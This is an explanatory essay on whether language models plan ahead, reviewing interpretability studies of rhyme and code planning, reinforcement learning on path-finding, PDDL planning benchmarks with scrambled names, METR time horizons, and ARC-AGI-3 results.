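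Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to calculate a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature for the "2" stopped it from using the formula. But the earliest such feature appeared at the word "find" in the instruction, apparently before the words specifying what to find. Since a language model can't use later words, that feature could hardly have been part of a plan for this formula. It may have had a more general role that the intervention disrupted.

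### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Size could explain the difference between Haiku and Gemma-2-2B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They looked at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where Haiku had represented its possible rhymes.

Probes could often predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and did so more often in the larger models. Ma and Rui then checked whether the models used this information. They ran the model on a first line with a different rhyme, copied its activations at the line break into the original run, and counted how often the second line changed to the new rhyme.

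| Model | New rhyme after changing the line break | New rhyme after changing the last word of the first line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information stored at the line break. Probes had also found information there in the other models, but changing it had little or no effect, even in the much larger Llama. These models apparently used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

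Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. About halfway through the network's layers, these heads copy information about the rhyme from the last word of the line to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while doing the same to random heads never did.

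This result rests on five pairs of prompts, which limits how far we can generalize from it. It also shows only that the model stores the rhyme sound early and uses it later. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the words in the middle of the line lead up to a particular last word, which is the requirement in Hanna and Ameisen's definition that the Qwen models didn't meet. Still, the comparison with Llama suggests that size alone doesn't determine whether a model develops this mechanism.

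Hanna and Ameisen found an even larger gap between what probes detect and what models use. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. But when the researchers replaced the activations at that point with those from a story that had led to a different animal, the model named that animal less than 10% of the time. Most of the sentences also contained nothing that prepared for a particular animal. For example, "A small, curious" could introduce a rabbit as easily as a fox.

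### What base models can do

Most of this evidence can't separate the effects of text prediction from those of later training. Two comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models help, though neither is conclusive.

In the first, Hanna and Ameisen gave base versions of the Qwen models the simple grammar tests. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models chose "an" slightly more reliably than the instruction-tuned ones. They did worse with "is" and "are", even though they could work out the number of animals. Hanna and Ameisen think this reflects the training data, since the sentences with "an" resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning emphasises mathematics. The base models' success with "an" suggests that prediction alone can produce planning over this very short range. But the researchers examined the features only in the instruction-tuned models, so they didn't confirm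 that the base models use the same mechanism.

Nainani and colleagues examined the internals of the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 of the tasks on which the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which that version had planned. The researchers had chosen tasks that the instruction-tuned model could already solve, so the base model could only match it or do worse. Its lower overall score is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning improves planning. The fact that it failed only on tasks in the planning group is more informative, although the groups are small.

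The base model's failures also suggest that it already had some planning ability for instruction tuning to improve. On the tetrahedral-number task, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula but also for a minus sign from a wrong one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. In another task, which asked for the largest number that a set of digits can form, the base model aimed for Python's "max" function instead of sorting the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose the right target but doesn't create the ability to aim for one.

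The longest distances in these studies are still short.

| Model | Training beyond prediction? | Task | How far ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small path-finding models | No | Finding a path in a graph | Up to 4 nodes | Correlation |
| Gemma-2-2B base | No | Short programs | Within one expression | Intervention |
| Gemma-2-2B Instruct | Yes | Short programs | 8 tokens in the sorting task | Intervention |
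| Qwen-3 14B | Yes | Choosing "a" or "an" | 1 word | Intervention |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Couplet | About 6 tokens | Intervention |
| Gemma-3-27B | Not specified | Couplet | About 8 tokens | Intervention |

Even the longest of these plans would fit within a line of verse or code. The Sokoban networks, by comparison, contained information about box moves 50 steps ahead. A token and a box move can represent very different amounts of progress, but researchers have not yet found a plan for an essay or a large program inside a language model.

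The models may look ahead even less in ordinary text. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on continuations of unrhymed text. The probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guesses based on how common each word was. A model could still have a general idea of where a paragraph is going, because the probes were trained to predict only exact tokens. But the result suggests that models don't routinely choose specific words far in advance, and that they look furthest ahead when writing couplets.

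Given the trend with size, larger models might make longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is difficult to learn, so a model first uses up simpler ways to improve its predictions. They also think teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during training, it is penalized for that one word, and the training text then supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction. If the model had to continue from its own "a", it would have to find a different job title or make a grammatical mistake.

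## Does reinforcement learning on text, mathematics and code produce planning?

During reinforcement learning, a language model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Developers use this kind of training mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

### Writing as acting

The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and gives it a problem. The model writes several attempts, each with some working and a final answer. A program scores each attempt by comparing the answer with the known solution or running the code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts. Supervised training, by contrast, makes it more likely to reproduce example answers that someone has supplied. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) defines the aim of this reward training as maximising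 the expected reward of the model's outputs, so nobody has to show the model what good working looks like.

Reinforcement learning on text is ordinary reinforcement learning with text as the environment. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) define the state as the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. Each token is added to the text, so each action changes the state the model acts on next, even though there is no space or physics.

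A model asked to turn 3 into 10 in three moves, by doubling or subtracting 1, might write "3, 6, 12, too far, back to 6, then 5, then 10" before it answers "double, subtract, double". The bad move to 12 uses a few extra tokens but isn't penalized, because only the final answer counts. If the checker accepts the answer, training makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts, including backtracking from dead ends. In this way, a model can learn to search in writing without anyone programming it to.

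Text alone gives a model little to interact with, because nothing outside the model responds until a checker scores its attempt. A code interpreter also responds during the attempt. Both kinds of training can combine acting, long horizons and variety without physical content or opponents.

As with any long chain of choices, a model that rarely succeeds gets little feedback. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If 20% of its attempts succeed, it will solve 97% of the problems at least once. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it will solve only 1.6% of them. What the model learned from text determines whether there are any successes for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

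### What reward adds to imitation

Wang and colleagues compared training by imitation with training by trial and error on a fixed graph of 100 numbered points with one-way links between some of them. A very small language model, with a single layer, read a start and a target and had to write a route between them. It first imitated ten random routes for each training pair of start and target, then practised on the same pairs by trial and error. Training used about a fifth of all the pairs, and the test used others.

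They proved that the best possible imitator copies the frequencies in its training routes if its next step depends only on the target and the current point. If ten training routes to point 40 pass through point 7, and seven of them continue to 12 and three to 31, then an imitator at 7 heading for 40 will continue to 12 with a probability of 70%. If no training route to 40 passes through 7, training doesn't determine what it does from 7, even if some routes show that 7 leads to 12 and others that 12 leads to 40, because imitation doesn't train it to combine the two facts.

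Trial and error did better because it gave the model new examples to learn from. Wang and colleagues showed that with a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 otherwise, the basic method of reward training is equivalent to imitating the model's own correct routes. As the model tries routes, it finds correct ones that were missing from the original data, learns from them, and can then find others. On Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the reward-trained models also learned more accurately which arrangements are one move apart.

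Reward first strengthens what the model already does sometimes. But after several rounds of training on easier routes, the model may become likely to write a route that it would practically never have written at the start.

A drawback of this training is that the model settles on fewer and fewer routes, even after it gets every training pair right. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model slows this narrowing but can lower accuracy. *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each step, preserved more variety when Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for reaching the target and penalised it for each impossible step.

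It is unclear whether any of these models plans. The proofs assume that the next step depends only on the target and the current point, and Wang and colleagues found that their trained networks behaved roughly this way, as would a lookup table with an entry for every pair of target and current point. Networks trained with reward learned these entries better than networks trained by imitation, but the experiment gives no sign that the network compares later steps when it chooses.

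Experiments on larger models are less controlled. In the Crafter study, reinforcement learning improved written plans only in models that had first been trained to imitate examples of planning, which suggests that starting ability matters in larger models too.

### "Language models can't plan"

Researchers have long tested planning with problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists the objects, the starting facts, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. A program can check every step of a proposed plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris that has to deliver a package to London. A *classical planner* solves such problems with a search algorithm that programmers wrote.

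Early language models were very bad at planning. PlanBench, a set of test problems that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2023, includes Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. The models of the time couldn't solve even these reliably. Asking models to reason step by step, or training them on more examples, didn't improve their planning much. Kambhampati argued in 2024 that language models can't plan but can help a system that does, by suggesting plans for a separate program to check.

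Corrêa and colleagues' results, which now include models from 2026, show that the claim is wrong about what models can achieve. The team generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

They then replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which never uses the meanings of the names.

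| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so Gemini's result is impressive. However, the language models need large clusters of specialised chips, while the planners typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core.

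The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is the result relevant to reward. Corrêa and colleagues think it likely comes from GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but the models may differ in many other ways. Corrêa and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, but they didn't test the model it started from, which would have been a useful control.

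### A scrambled blocks problem

In the example below, block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The right-hand column shows the same problem with invented names.

| | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A; A and B are on the table; C and B are clear | pred7(k4, k1); pred2(k1); pred2(k9); pred5(k4); pred5(k9) |
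| Goal | A is on B; B is on C | pred7(k1, k9); pred7(k9, k4) |
| One action | *Unstack x from y.* Requires: x is on y, x is clear. Result: x is on the table, y is clear, x is no longer on y | *act8(x, y).* Requires: pred7(x, y), pred5(x). Result: pred2(x), pred5(y), no longer pred7(x, y) |
| Other action | *Stack x on y.* Requires: x is on the table, x and y are clear. Result: x is on y, x is no longer on the table, y is no longer clear | *act3(x, y).* Requires: pred2(x), pred5(x), pred5(y). Result: pred7(x, y), no longer pred2(x), no longer pred5(y) |
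| Shortest plan | Unstack C from A; stack B on C; stack A on B | act8(k4, k1); act3(k9, k4); act3(k1, k9) |

A solver that works on one goal at a time has trouble in either version. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can lift B. If it immediately puts B on C, A is stuck at the bottom.

The left-hand version lets a reader picture the blocks and remember that towers are built from the bottom up, while the right-hand version gives only the rules. If a model's skill consisted of associations with words like "stack" and "table", scrambling the words should ruin it, as it did for GPT-4.1. Scrambling reduced the number of problems solved by less than 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by about 26% for GPT-5.

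Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised the puzzle from the structure of the rules in four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, and never did so in the other four. This allows a rough check on how much recognition helped. With scrambled names, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Remembering the puzzle therefore doesn't explain how well it performed with the scrambled names.

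*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) later found a larger effect. Gradually renaming the relations in Blocksworld problems reduced a language model's rate of valid plans from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer. The extra failures were badly formed actions and actions whose requirements weren't met, which looks more like losing track of the rules than choosing a poor sequence of actions. A drop after renaming may therefore occur because the model misreads unfamiliar words, even if the planning itself doesn't depend on familiar ones.

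### Solving without comparing

A model can produce a valid plan without looking ahead. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems with a well-known recipe, by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This recipe solves any Blocksworld problem, however large, including the three-block problem above, without comparing sequences of moves. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, but an elevator can carry passengers one at a time, at about four steps each. Such plans are better evidence of accuracy over a long stretch of text than of planning.

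Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, even one with unnecessary steps, which makes it easier to score well by following a recipe. They note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

Sokoban, where pushes can be irreversible, has no such recipe. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of its 45 problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In a domain about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, where the action patterns repeat, Gemini solved 44 and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Gemini's overall lead over the planner therefore comes partly from domains where comparing routes may matter least. Still, Gemini solved 14 Sokoban problems with scrambled names, while GPT-4.1 had solved none even with ordinary names.

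In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the abilities that planning requires. They gave 1,040 questions about planning problems to models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what an action would change. Others were about sequences of actions, such as whether a situation can ever be reached, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

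The answers fitted a statistical model in which the chance of success is the chance of getting the steps right multiplied by the chance of getting the destinations right. If those chances are 90% and 20%, the model being tested succeeds 18% of the time, and perfect handling of steps would raise this only to 20%. Larger models and models that reasoned in writing were better at the steps but hardly better at the destinations. Giving the models files to record the situations they had visited and the dead ends they had found didn't help much.

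Seeing where a sequence of actions could lead is central to planning, so the result suggests that not every gain from written reasoning is a gain in planning. But the models are small by 2026 standards, and Huang and colleagues varied size and prompting, not training, so their result can't show that reinforcement learning fails to teach the harder ability.

### Tasks that take people hours

Software work is messier than formal problems, whose rules are all written out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses software work as the basis for the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Lee (2026) lists these values in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

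| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

AI time horizons have grown faster since o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. They took 21 months to rise from 4 to 40 minutes, then grew 18-fold in the next 14 months. The contrast may be even stronger than these figures suggest, because most of the earlier increase fell between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere in that range are about equally hard for AI.

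The estimates at the top of the table are very uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizons might need to be cut by about 30% to correct for errors in the human times, but couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

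A time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead a model has to look. A programmer may spend six hours on a task but learn what to fix next from a failed test every few minutes. An agent could finish that task by reacting well to one error message after another. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, and METR acknowledges, that a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. An agent can most easily do without a plan under these conditions.

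The models also depend heavily on writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests in which models had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes in these tests, and horizons measured this way have doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The questions came from 43 other benchmarks, so this figure isn't directly comparable with METR's horizons of hours. Still, most of what these models can do over a long task seems to come from working in text and seeing results rather than from latent planning.

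METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November 2026 results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new tests of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's figures imply.

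### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 abstract, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Unlike in METR's tasks, where the model is told what to achieve, a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The games are 2D puzzles with about as much physical content as Sokoban.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring favours thinking before acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each completed level is the number of human actions divided by the number of model actions, then squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where a good human player takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Reasoning between actions doesn't lower the score, but extra actions do, so a model can't get a high score by trying everything.

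Every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three ways in which these two slightly later models still failed. They identified what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it, they misidentified a puzzle as some other game, or they completed one level without learning anything they could use on the next. Their main problem was the lack of a correct world model, which makes planning difficult.

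According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model had scored 62.7% on the benchmark with the foundation's standard setup by September 2026. It wrote down how unfamiliar games worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. This is a very clear description of written-out planning with a learned world model, in a setting with almost no physics.

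However, Astra's total score doesn't show how much of its improvement came from planning, because ARC Prize says the games test four abilities: exploring, modelling, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Memory also made a large difference. In the standard setup, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. When a different setup preserved its reasoning between moves, the same model scored 98.6% at the same effort, and its best score at any effort was 99.9%.

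An earlier model shows the effect more clearly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning between steps and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six after these changes. This is a crude causal test, since the model does much worse when its written reasoning is removed. But the deleted text contained both what the model had found out about the game and what it intended to do, so the test can't separate planning from remembering.

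### What went into the training

All these results come from models whose developers don't disclose their training data in any detail. This limits what one can conclude about where the planning came from.

The data probably include a lot of interactive practice. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that better training environments, especially for software work, drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. It calculated that a company willing to spend a twentieth of its budget on environments could have a billion dollars for them, enough for a million at $1,000 each. If these outside estimates are roughly right, the leading models are poor evidence about whether text prediction alone produces planning, but they can still be evidence about whether planning can arise without a simulated physical world.

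Developers may also have prepared for particular tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format of the games had become public. Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though this is unproven. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The same doubt applies to Astra because it came out later.

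The other problem is harder to remove, because text describes physical life. People who have stacked boxes and packed cars wrote much of what these models are trained on. Scrambling the names in a blocks problem removes the familiar words but not what the model learned from millions of sentences about putting things on top of other things. Someone who believes that planning has physical roots can argue that the models acquired it from the writing of people who act in the physical world.

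That reply weakens the claim considerably. It requires only that somebody acted in a real physical world, rather than that the learner itself acted in a simulated one. Corrêa and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim unless the undisclosed training included a lot of practice in simulated worlds, which nobody outside the companies can rule out. The results don't count against the weaker claim. To test the weaker claim, researchers would have to train a network from scratch on something like proofs or scrambled planning problems, with rewards and no human text, and then look inside it for plans, as others did with Sokoban.

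### Code and mathematics first?

Ngo expected AI to become good at code and mathematics before it became agentic. The part about code and mathematics has held up very well. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. But METR's staff could find no use for the tests that models designed for evaluating AI.

Ngo thought machines would overtake people early in mathematics because human evolution never rewarded it, but that may not be the main reason. A simpler explanation, from Newsroom America's summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*, is that programs can check code and mathematics automatically, so developers can reward success there. Choosing a good research direction is hard to reward because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. Evolution didn't prepare people for that either, so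 Ngo's reason alone wouldn't predict the difference.

Ngo was less accurate in predicting that models would master code before learning to act. If Redwood is right, they became good at code partly by acting in environments where they ran programs and dealt with the results. The same models now work through tasks that take people hours. They consider courses of action, judge them by results and revise them, which at least partly covers three of Ngo's six components of agency. Solving a conjecture or a puzzle game is much weaker evidence of goals that extend beyond the task, and Ngo's prediction that agency would come later was about agency in this fuller sense.
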